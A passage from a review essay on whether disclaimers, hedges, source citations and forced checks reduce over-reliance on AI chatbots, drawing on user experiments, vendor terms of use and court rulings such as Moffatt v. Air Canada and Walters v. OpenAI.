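| Followed helpful advice | 66% | 71% |
| Followed unhelpful advice | 56% | 44% |
| Difference | 10 points | 27 points |
| Ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 |

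People who saw the disclaimer also gained less confidence after following wrong advice than after following right advice, which was not true of the other groups. But the improvement in the ratio is only just significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers made nine comparisons of this kind on the logic questions without adjusting for the number of tests. The share of correct final answers did not differ significantly between the groups.

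When the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar, the disclaimer made them move less towards the model's estimate, but it did not make them noticeably better at telling when that estimate was better than their own. If reliance means moving more than halfway towards the model's number, the disclaimer reduced reliance on helpful estimates from 80 to 74 per cent and on unhelpful ones from 61 to 53 per cent, which left the gap between them at about 20 points.

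*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, an earlier study by Bo with a different team, tested a similar warning in a real course. In spring 2024, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave students on a Canadian university's database course an AI tutor built on GPT-4. The 199 students who took part earned bonus marks. They answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. For some students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy, and the wording changed from reply to reply.

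The question was hard and the tutor often gave poor explanations, so students lost an average of 0.10 of a mark out of 1 after consulting it. They also became more confident in their answers. Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for those who didn't see them (p = 0.06). Those who saw the reminders also changed slightly fewer parts of their answer, 1.04 on average compared with 1.26, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.19). The only statistically significant difference was in the length of messages to the tutor, which averaged 26 words with the reminders and 22 without. The researchers suggest that the reminders may have encouraged students to explain their thinking in more detail.

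These results are consistent with less reliance on wrong advice, but the evidence is weaker than the researchers' recommendation to adopt disclaimers implies. The tutor was so often unhelpful on this question that the experiment is also a poor test of whether the reminders would put students off good advice.

### Why the results differ

The experiments varied in the warning's placement and wording, whether people had already answered for themselves, and what they could use to judge the advice.

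| Experiment | Warning | Own answer first? | Means of judging the advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues | ChatGPT's notice, displayed prominently | Yes | Medical training, but the cases fitted both diagnoses | No detectable change |
| Spearing and colleagues, first experiment | ChatGPT's notice, after the article | No | Little knowledge of the topic | No detectable change |
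| Liao and Sundar | Small icon | No | General knowledge | No fall in trust |
| Nahar and colleagues | Tag with every answer | No | General knowledge | More errors recognised, sharing unchanged |
| Bo and colleagues, logic | Sentence at the end of the advice | Yes | The text of the question | Better use of advice |
| Bo and colleagues, beans | Same sentence | Yes | A photograph with many beans hidden | Less reliance, no better judgement |
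| Bo, Kumar and colleagues | Varied reminder at the end of each reply | Yes | Course material and follow-up questions | Smaller loss of marks, borderline |

The wording of a warning may matter. The current ChatGPT notice had no detectable effect in either experiment that used it, while an earlier, slightly more informative version helped Nahar's participants. Bo's two teams used even more specific sentences, which gave users a reason to check, namely that the model might not know enough about their situation. But none of these experiments compared the wordings directly, so the pattern could have another cause.

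Placement and timing are less promising explanations. The warnings that helped all appeared with individual answers, but so did the one Kıyak's medical students saw. Spearing's notice may have come too late, since people had already read the whole article, but the sentence that helped on the logic questions also came at the end of the advice.

Whether people already had their own answer doesn't explain which warnings worked either. The notice made no difference to Kıyak's students, who had one, but the tag helped Nahar's participants, who didn't. Having an answer might still strengthen a warning, because someone who has already worked through a problem can compare the advice with their own answer. The disclaimers that Bo's teams tested may therefore help an employee less if they go straight to the assistant.

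The logic and bean tasks give the best clue to how the disclaimer might work, because the same people saw the same disclaimer in the same position in both. A logic question contains everything needed to test an answer, so someone who looks again may find the flaw. A photograph of a jar gives much less to check an estimate against, because most of the beans are hidden. If the disclaimer worked, it did so by making participants reason about the question again, since the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources.

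This would also explain why warnings helped with general-knowledge questions but not with trickle-down economics. Nahar and colleagues similarly say of their own result that motivation to spot errors helps only people with enough ability or knowledge to spot them. The result for Liao and Sundar's icon fits this explanation less well, since most adults could probably have recognised the claim about ginger as absurd. But a small icon is easy to overlook, so it may have failed because people didn't notice it. The explanation is tentative because it rests on comparing experiments that differed in many ways.

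If it is right, a general warning would help the HR officer more than the employee. The officer knows the leave rules and thought 24 weeks sounded high, so a reminder at that moment might be enough to make the officer check. The employee has no such doubt for the warning to strengthen.

### Warnings in everyday use

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have weak and mixed effects, but only three of the 18 studies in their summary table tested a general warning: those by Kıyak, by Spearing and by Bo and Wan with their colleagues. Nahar's experiment and the classroom experiment, which they don't discuss, would make the evidence look somewhat more favourable, while Liao and Sundar's and Knor's would make it look less favourable. "Mixed" is a fair description of the whole set, and the benefits found are small or statistically fragile.

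A bigger problem is that almost none of this evidence comes from workplaces. Blanchard and colleagues found that field studies of organisations' own chatbots are rare. They also found that researchers usually measure whether people relied on an answer, but not whether they doubted it or tried to check it, so it is often unclear at which step a warning failed. The experiments are also short. Half of Nahar's participants finished within 16 minutes and half of Bo's within 10, so neither experiment shows what happens after people have seen the same warning for months. Both of Bo's teams expect the effect of a disclaimer to fade. Varying the wording might slow this down, as might showing the warning only when errors are likely, though that would make it a specific cue rather than a general warning.

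People at work may also think that checking is somebody else's job. Many students in the classroom experiment trusted the tutor because their instructor had approved it. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes they picked up from it would count against the tutor, not them. An employee could reasonably feel the same about an assistant provided by HR. The company may have legal reasons for displaying a notice, but by doing so it asks staff to doubt a tool it has told them to use.

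In one large field experiment, cautions in a chatbot's answers accompanied changes in behaviour. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a Chinese public hospital and randomly offered some patients a chatbot to consult before seeing the doctor. The chatbot attached cautions to 88 per cent of its mentions of antibiotics and 91 per cent of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 95 per cent of the time. Only 17 per cent of patients with access used it, but access still reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87 per cent, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23 per cent.

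Unlike a general warning, these cautions about side effects and the risks of self-medication gave patients something specific to raise with the doctor. They were also about the medicine rather than the chatbot, so a patient who became warier of antibiotics was relying on the AI. Patients with access to the chatbot reported that they were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Chen and colleagues randomised access to the chatbot but not the cautions, so the rest of its advice may have caused some or all of the change.

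An organisation could test a general warning on its own assistant in much the same way, by showing the warning to a random half of its staff. It would need to record whether people opened the handbook or contacted HR, and whether they still acted on answers that later proved wrong, because the number of people who clicked "I understand" wouldn't measure any of this.

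## Do sources, stated confidence and built-in checks work better than general warnings?

Unlike a general warning, a specific cue is tied to one answer or one kind of question, so it can show employees which answers to check. Suppose an HR assistant answers 100 questions and gets five wrong. A notice under every answer leaves employees with 100 answers to check. If the assistant instead marks ten answers as uncertain, and four of the five errors are among them, employees can find those four by checking ten answers rather than 100.

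Other cues, such as a link to the handbook page, don't identify errors but make answers easier to check. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that the more reliable effects came from cues that make checking easier, such as sources. They suggest that explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

Specific cues can also mislead people in ways a general warning is less likely to. An employee may assume that an unmarked answer has been approved, or that a link proves the answer is right.

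### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources on 308 American adults. An explanation here means any supporting detail a model adds to its answer, whether or not it describes how the model reached that answer. Each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

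| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

In the first row, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, as a safeguard should, but general warnings have rarely done this.

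Sources alone gave the best protection against wrong answers, but they aren't always the best choice. Adding an explanation to the sources gained 6.5 points when Theta was right and lost 8.7 points when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better assistant, the explanation would produce more correct answers overall once the assistant was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. If adopting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as missing a right one, the threshold rises to about 80 per cent, which a good HR assistant would still pass.

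Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37 per cent of the time if they opened a link, 24 per cent if they left the links unopened and about 20 per cent if there were no links. People chose whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Those who opened a link still usually gave the wrong answer in these cases, although all the links were real and relevant and the pages were mostly accurate. Links also raised participants' confidence. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, they rated their confidence at 5.43 out of 7 with links and 4.92 without.

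Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves, so readers could spot a problem without checking an outside source. One explanation included the claim that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, but it also gave figures of around 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still agreed with 69.7 per cent of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3 per cent when the explanation was consistent. Only three questions produced such contradictions, and the researchers didn't plant them, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

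An answer about leave would contain a similar clue if it quoted the limit of 12 weeks in 12 months and then promised 24 weeks. An organisation can't count on its assistant's errors being this visible, but Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them for the reader.

### Stating how sure the model is

An assistant's answers can also express uncertainty. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For some of them, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", and for others, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems…".

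| Group | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly improved participants' overall accuracy, and the gain came from questions the AI got wrong. The group without AI still did best overall, but the AI in the study was wrong half the time, and few organisations would deploy such an assistant.

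The hedges helped even though they contained no information about which answers were wrong, because the researchers had placed them at random. They helped partly because people could act on their doubts. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34 per cent of hedged answers and 23 per cent of the others. They were also better at rejecting wrong answers that had no hedge, getting 44 per cent of those questions right, compared with 33 per cent in the group that never saw hedges. The first-person hedges therefore seem to have made people warier of the whole system, much as a successful general warning would. The drawback was that people in that group were less willing to use the system again.

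The researchers have thin evidence for their conclusion that the choice between first-person and impersonal wording matters. Of the two hedged groups, only the first-person one differed significantly from the group without hedges, but the two did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. On individual answers, the impersonal hedge lowered agreement more (from 85 to 71 per cent) than the first-person hedge did (from 80 to 73 per cent).

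A hedge should be more useful if it appears when the model is likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined how well a model's text conveys its internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. Across the experiments, 301 people read answers from three older models and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

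The researchers measured discrimination as how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities therefore held useful information that the text didn't convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

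Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal confidence. To simulate an honest assistant, they kept only the ratings for answers whose wording happened to match that confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Participants never used such an assistant directly, so the result only suggests what one might achieve.

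Matched wording improved participants' estimates in the multiple-choice experiments, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, whereas the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Participants in the medical experiment could search the web when they had doubts, which probably explains why hedges improved their answers. An employee who reads "I'm not sure how these two kinds of leave combine" likewise needs a handbook or a person to ask.

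Getting a model to hedge at the right moments is also difficult. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' spontaneous expressions of doubt matched their accuracy poorly. Displaying uncertainty visually instead of in words may not help either. When Bo and colleagues highlighted uncertain words in advice on logic questions, the ratio they used to measure appropriate reliance didn't improve significantly.

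### Telling people where a system fails

An organisation that has tested its assistant can base warnings on the weaknesses it found instead of the model's own confidence. For example, if the assistant is good at locating forms but bad at combining leave entitlements, the organisation can show a note whenever someone asks about combined leave.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested notes like this with 225 people, who had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. The AI was a mock-up, not a language model, so the researchers could decide where it failed. It was 95 per cent accurate on 20 of the 30 items that each person saw. The other ten were in two groups of five, such as pairs of similar woodpeckers, on which it was 40 and 20 per cent accurate. Some participants saw a note beside each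 of these ten items, giving the AI's accuracy on that kind of item. The notes therefore marked seven of the AI's eight errors, which makes them a better guide than most organisations could provide.

People with the AI and the notes were significantly more accurate than people without AI on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images, where people working alone already scored about 90 per cent. The notes did not significantly raise overall accuracy on any task compared with having the AI without notes. The experiment had only about 25 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but Blanchard and colleagues give the notes too much credit when they say they improved error verification and appropriate reliance across all three domains.

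The notes helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answers without notes did worse than people with no AI, and the notes removed that harm. With the reviews, the notes didn't improve people's accuracy on the marked items. The AI was wrong about four in five reviews with many exclamation marks, so people could have got most of them right by choosing the opposite answer. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. The higher accuracy on reviews came mainly from following the AI on unmarked items, where it was nearly always right. That was sensible in this experiment, but if an organisation overlooked one of its assistant's weak spots, staff could follow the assistant's mistakes there with extra confidence.

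### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

The strongest evidence that a specific cue can backfire comes from a study by Chanda and colleagues. Their system, CORA, searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, then uses a language model to write an answer that draws on the retrieved passages and cites them. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

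Physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across the 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. They scored about 64 per cent overall for both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, but the results differed greatly depending on what they thought of the citations.

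| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None supported CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| At least one supported it | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

When CORA was wrong but a citation seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A cited passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question. Citations to the handbook could mislead the pregnant employee in the same way, because the pages on pregnancy and birth could each mention 12 weeks without saying that she can add the two periods together.

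Trusting a citation that seemed supportive was still reasonable on average. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one citation supported the answer, CORA was right 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent otherwise. The second row of the table covers 144 cases in which CORA or the physician was right, but not both. Physicians got the right answer in 101 of them, and would have got 121 right if they had always followed CORA. This count treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they may not be in medicine, but it does show that citations can improve the average result while making the remaining errors harder to catch.

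The size of the effect is uncertain. The figures for wrong advice come from groups of 23 and 25 cases, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 34.8 per cent runs from 17 to 53 per cent. The researchers also didn't randomise whether a citation seemed supportive. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have rated the passages more generously, which would make the ratings partly a result of their trust rather than its cause. Everyone saw citations, so the study can't show how much they contributed to the improvement in accuracy, and some of it may have come from looking at the question again.

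Theta's links reduced reliance on wrong answers, and the difference may be due to where the sources came from. The researchers had added those links separately, and the linked pages were mostly accurate, so a reader could find evidence against a wrong answer. CORA's citations were the passages the model had used to produce its answer, so they were more likely to look consistent with it. Most workplace assistants connected to a handbook also work this way. Chanda and colleagues propose testing systems that flag a weak search, or that indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject.

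The physicians also had help that office staff wouldn't usually get. They had to judge every passage before deciding, and the system highlighted the relevant sentences.

### A search engine beside the chatbot

If the assistant's own citations can mislead, an independent source might be safer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, a chatbot's answer to each and a button that opened Google results. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited, so the study didn't rely on them to report whether they had checked.

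Over-reliance persisted. Eighty-two participants visited non-AI websites for all six questions, and 63 visited none. Only 1 per cent of these visits came through links in the chatbot's answers, which suggests that people who wanted to check preferred to look elsewhere.

People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, but visiting ordinary websites did not predict accuracy. People were no more accurate on questions where they used other AI tools more than usual, so the overall difference may come from the kind of person who uses these tools often. Participants whose chatbot used emojis and an enthusiastic tone agreed with its wrong answers more often (p = 0.03), though their accuracy was not significantly lower.

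The experiment was a hard test for web search because the researchers chose questions on which websites conflict. The chatbot's wrong answer was usually the most common misleading search result, so a search could lead people back to the same error. A question about a company's leave policy should be easier to settle. The study shows that some over-reliance remained when people could search, but it doesn't show how much search prevented, because every group had a search button.

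People who can use a search engine may not do so once they have an answer. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people without AI reported searching the internet for 93 per cent of their answers. People who saw the AI's answers without hedges reported doing so for 19 per cent.

### Requiring a step before people can rely on the answer

An organisation can instead build in a check that users can't skip. A common version asks people for their own answer before showing the AI's, so that they can compare the two.

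*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on steps of this kind, known as cognitive forcing functions, in which people made decisions about nutrition with AI suggestions. The steps reduced over-reliance significantly more than simply explaining the AI's recommendations did. However, there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. The steps also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, so in a company they might help least with the staff who are least inclined to check.

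Answering first is not enough on its own. The physicians in the CORA study always did so, but they still gave up their correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong. The people who took Bo and colleagues' logic test also answered first, and without any other safeguard they still followed more than half of the unhelpful advice. The step also suits the HR officer better than the employee, who would have to guess. Opening the handbook page first, or pressing a compulsory check button like the one Liao and Sundar tested, might help the employee more.

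Any such step takes time. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people spent about 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they had sources but didn't open them. If a required check added a minute to each of 1,000 questions a week, it would take about 17 hours of staff time, much of it spent confirming answers that were already right. Staff who find this tedious may click through without reading, or take their questions to a chatbot without the check.

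A company could reduce the burden of the check by requiring it only for questions its assistant often gets wrong, such as those about combining two kinds of leave. It would first have to find those questions through testing, and none of these experiments limited a forced check to questions the AI was known to get wrong often.

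## What do disclaimers do for the organisations that issue them?

A disclaimer can be meant both to inform readers that an answer may be wrong and to limit the organisation's liability when it is. An organisation may want a general warning even if readers ignore it, because the warning could help in a legal dispute.

These purposes call for different wording. The pregnant employee would benefit from a narrow warning at the right moment, such as "This assistant often makes mistakes about combining two kinds of leave. Ask HR before you plan your absence." The employer's lawyer might dislike that warning because it admits a known fault and doesn't cover other kinds of error. "For general information only" covers every kind of error but gives the employee no idea what to check. Terms of use can also bind people who accept them without reading them, so a company that mainly wants legal protection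 has less need to make the warning noticeable.

### Microsoft's terms for Copilot

In its terms of use for the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft (2025) cautions that responses may "seem convincing but are incomplete, inaccurate, or inappropriate" and asks users to check information before acting on it. It later states that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and advises users not to rely on it for anything important. Under the same heading, users accept sole responsibility for any response they share and agree to cover Microsoft's losses from claims over their use of Copilot.

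The passage about convincing errors describes a real danger. The line about entertainment is much less informative, because people use Copilot for other things and Microsoft encourages them to. Readers who notice this may take the sensible advice around that line less seriously.

Microsoft added the "entertainment purposes only" wording to Copilot's terms in October 2025, in a rewrite meant to make them clearer. Similar wording had been there since 2023. Users spotted the line in spring 2026 and mocked it on social media. According to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* (2026), Microsoft called it "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion in Bing and promised to change it in the next update.

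Microsoft's descriptions of Copilot give a very different impression. In an August transparency note about the consumer version, Microsoft (2026) presents Copilot as a way to get "from idea to finished work, all in one place". In the same note, the company encourages people to double-check facts and explains that Copilot can misrepresent even a reliable web page. The warning is useful, but readers have to find it in a long document, and "finished work" suggests that no further checking is needed.

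Some of the press criticism was unfair, however. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) contrasted the disclaimer with a price that businesses pay for Microsoft 365 Copilot, but the consumer terms don't apply to that product unless a particular app or service states that they do. Microsoft allows only personal use of the consumer version, which would rule out using it for an HR officer's guidance note.

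Other developers' terms are less odd. ITPro quotes xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, asking users not to treat output as "the sole source of truth or factual information", and reports that OpenAI uses the same language. This wording at least implies that people will use the output and should consult a second source.

Marketing may also weaken the legal protection that the terms provide. *LLM let you down?*, an article by the law firm CMS, notes that contracts can't exclude liability for fraud, so a customer who bought an AI tool because of exaggerated claims might recover the licence fees and other losses even if the contract favours the vendor. Proving that the vendor knew a claim was false is difficult, so CMS expects customers to argue instead that the marketing implied something untrue. However, the investors who tried this in the case it cites lost at trial.

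### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline about the discount, though there is no evidence that the deadline came up. Moffatt paid full price and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

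Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly given wrong information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on this information and lost money.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason why customers should trust one page more than the chatbot, or should have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

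Source links can help people catch errors, but they may not shift responsibility from the organisation to the reader. The airline lost the Moffatt case even though its chatbot's reply to Moffatt included a link to the right answer.

The ruling doesn't show that disclaimers are useless in law, though. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never supplied them, so Rivers rejected that defence for lack of evidence and had no warning about chatbot errors to assess. A small-claims tribunal's decisions also don't bind the courts. And the airline never explained how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

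Blanchard and colleagues cite the case when they conclude that disclosure appears to give organisations only limited protection from liability. They may well be right, but the case is weak support because nobody produced a disclaimer in it. They also cite court sanctions for invented citations, but those cases involve lawyers, who have a professional duty to check their filings that most chatbot users don't have.

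### Walters v. OpenAI

Warnings helped OpenAI defend a defamation case in the United States. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary included a made-up accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl found the claim suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for the company without a trial.

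*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Goldman (2025), quotes the order at length and sets out the court's three independent grounds for ruling in OpenAI's favour. First, the court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because ChatGPT had repeatedly displayed warnings about mistakes. Second, it found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and the court refused to treat releasing a product known to make mistakes as negligence in itself. Third, Walters had conceded that the false accusation caused no actual damage.

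The warnings also helped OpenAI on the question of fault. As a public figure, Walters had to prove "actual malice", which in American law means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The court regarded OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them as evidence against actual malice.

Besides receiving the warnings, however, Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, sat on the foundation's board, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information. Riehl is closer to the HR officer in the leave example who thinks 24 weeks sounds high than to the employee who has no idea. The court didn't have to decide whether the same warnings would have been enough for a reader without that knowledge.

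Goldman thinks such a weak lawsuit offers limited guidance, but says that if disclaimers alone can defeat a defamation claim, all lawsuits of this type would fail. Goldman also worries that judging OpenAI by industry practice favours a company large enough to set that practice.

Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that the reasoning will hold up as people come to trust AI more. If a company's advertising persuades people that its model is reliable, the company will find it harder to argue that a reasonable user wouldn't believe the output. Tedone expects the harder cases to involve people who rely on a false statement or spread it. If Riehl had published the accusation, the article's readers would not have seen ChatGPT's warnings, and Walters could have suffered real harm.

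### German rulings in 2026

Two German courts took a stricter view in May 2026. One case concerned a cosmetic surgery clinic whose website chatbot gave its two managing directors specialist titles they didn't hold. On 12 May the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop making these claims (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). The judges treated the chatbot as part of the clinic's business rather than a third party. They also held that the clinic would be responsible even if it had trained the chatbot only on accurate data, so giving an assistant a correct handbook may not protect an employer from liability.

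DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the ruling as consistent with Moffatt. But the ruling concerns unfair competition, and no customer had to prove a loss. It was also not final when Eckert wrote, because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

We can learn more about warnings from the other case, in which two related publishing companies complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. When someone searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", the overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. Google's AI had mixed up the publishers with unrelated companies. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the source listed first didn't mention the publishers.

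Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check its AI overview against the links. The Munich court, LG München I (2026), accepted that this might be true but ruled against Google on most points. People generally don't escape liability for a statement just because further research could disprove it. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which can be unlawful on its own if people understand it without reading the article. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone thought it unreliable and had to check every link.

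The judges identified a conflict between marketing a product and warning about it. Google offers overviews to save people from reading the underlying pages, so it is awkward for Google to defend a false overview by arguing that people should have read those pages.

The overview was labelled as AI-generated but didn't warn that it might be wrong, so the court didn't decide whether a clear warning would have helped. The ruling is an interim injunction, and Xpert.Digital (2026) reports that Google intends to appeal. The outcome differs from Walters partly because German law allows this kind of injunction without proof of fault, whereas Walters had to prove fault. The publishers had also complained to Google before going to court, and the judges noted that even then Google failed to compare the overview with its sources.

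German courts don't treat AI answers the same way in every area of law. In September 2025 a Hamburg court barred xAI from spreading a false statement about an association through Grok's account on X, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. But the law firm SKW Schwarz reports that on 1 June 2026 a Berlin court treated AI answers as a search and information format, in a trademark case about AI-generated text that recommended cheaper alternatives to branded perfumes. That case was not about whether an answer was true.

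An employer with an HR assistant would probably resemble Air Canada more than OpenAI, because it would be giving staff information about its own rules through its own channel, and staff would have good reason to believe it. A one-line notice might still help in court, but Moffatt, Walters and the Munich case all leave open whether it would defeat a claim by someone who reasonably believed the answer and lost money.

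### The decline of medical disclaimers

Companies can also put a warning in the answer itself, but answers to health questions now include one much less often. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* summarises a study in which researchers gave 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images to models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers. They counted statements that the model was not qualified to give medical guidance, but not advice alone to see a doctor.

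About 26 per cent of outputs included a disclaimer in 2022, compared with about 1 per cent in 2025. The rate fell for every model. DeepSeek gave no disclaimers at all, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok gave none when analysing images. Google's models included more than the others. These figures cover only the outputs, so they don't show whether a fixed notice appeared elsewhere on the screen.

The 11 per cent rate in *Curbside Chatbots* is higher, but it isn't evidence that medical disclaimers are coming back, because that audit used different models and covered only mental health, where developers may be more cautious.

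There is a reasonable case for dropping disclaimers. Models have improved, so disclaimers appear beside correct answers more often than they used to, and people learn to skip text that rarely matters. The experiments on general warnings also give little reason to think readers lose much protection without them. Advice to see a professional is arguably more useful than a statement about the model's qualifications, because it gives the reader something to do. Most of the answers in *Curbside Chatbots* included this advice.

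But better models don't necessarily reduce harm, because people may also trust them more. Suppose a model gives 10 wrong answers in every 100 and readers act on four of them. A later model gives only four wrong answers in every 100, but readers have stopped checking and act on all four. The error rate has fallen by more than half, but readers still act on the same number of wrong answers.

A disclaimer can also give readers information unrelated to the error rate, such as the fact that a model commenting on a chest X-ray has not examined the patient and has no professional duty towards them. People who copy a whole answer into an email will also copy any disclaimer inside it, unless they delete it.

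The case for dropping a standard disclaimer is therefore stronger than the case for giving no warning at all. A model could omit the disclaimer when answering how long a cold lasts but keep a specific caution for a mammogram. However, the fall in disclaimers to about 1 per cent across questions and images doesn't suggest that developers were selective in this way.

### Notices that the user is talking to an AI

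Some warnings are now compulsory, but they have a different purpose. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required that users be told when they are communicating with an AI, as Eckert notes. Blanchard and colleagues note that Article 50 also requires AI-generated content to be identifiable.

These rules address whether people know they are dealing with AI, not whether its answers are right. A correctly labelled HR assistant could still tell an employee the wrong amount of leave. Such a notice wouldn't have helped Moffatt, since both sides accepted that the chat was not with an Air Canada employee. Labelling AI-generated text could do more for people who receive it second-hand, if the label stays with the text.

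American rules on reminders are mostly about emotional dependence. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes policies and legislation, in places such as New York and California, that require chatbots to regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. These measures followed deaths by suicide linked to ChatGPT and Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters. The reminders are meant to make people less attached to a chatbot by keeping them aware that it can't feel emotion.

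The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in an opinion paper published in February 2026. They point to several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots became strongly attached even though they knew their companion wasn't human. Reminders might even strengthen the attachment, because people often confide in a chatbot believing it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them.

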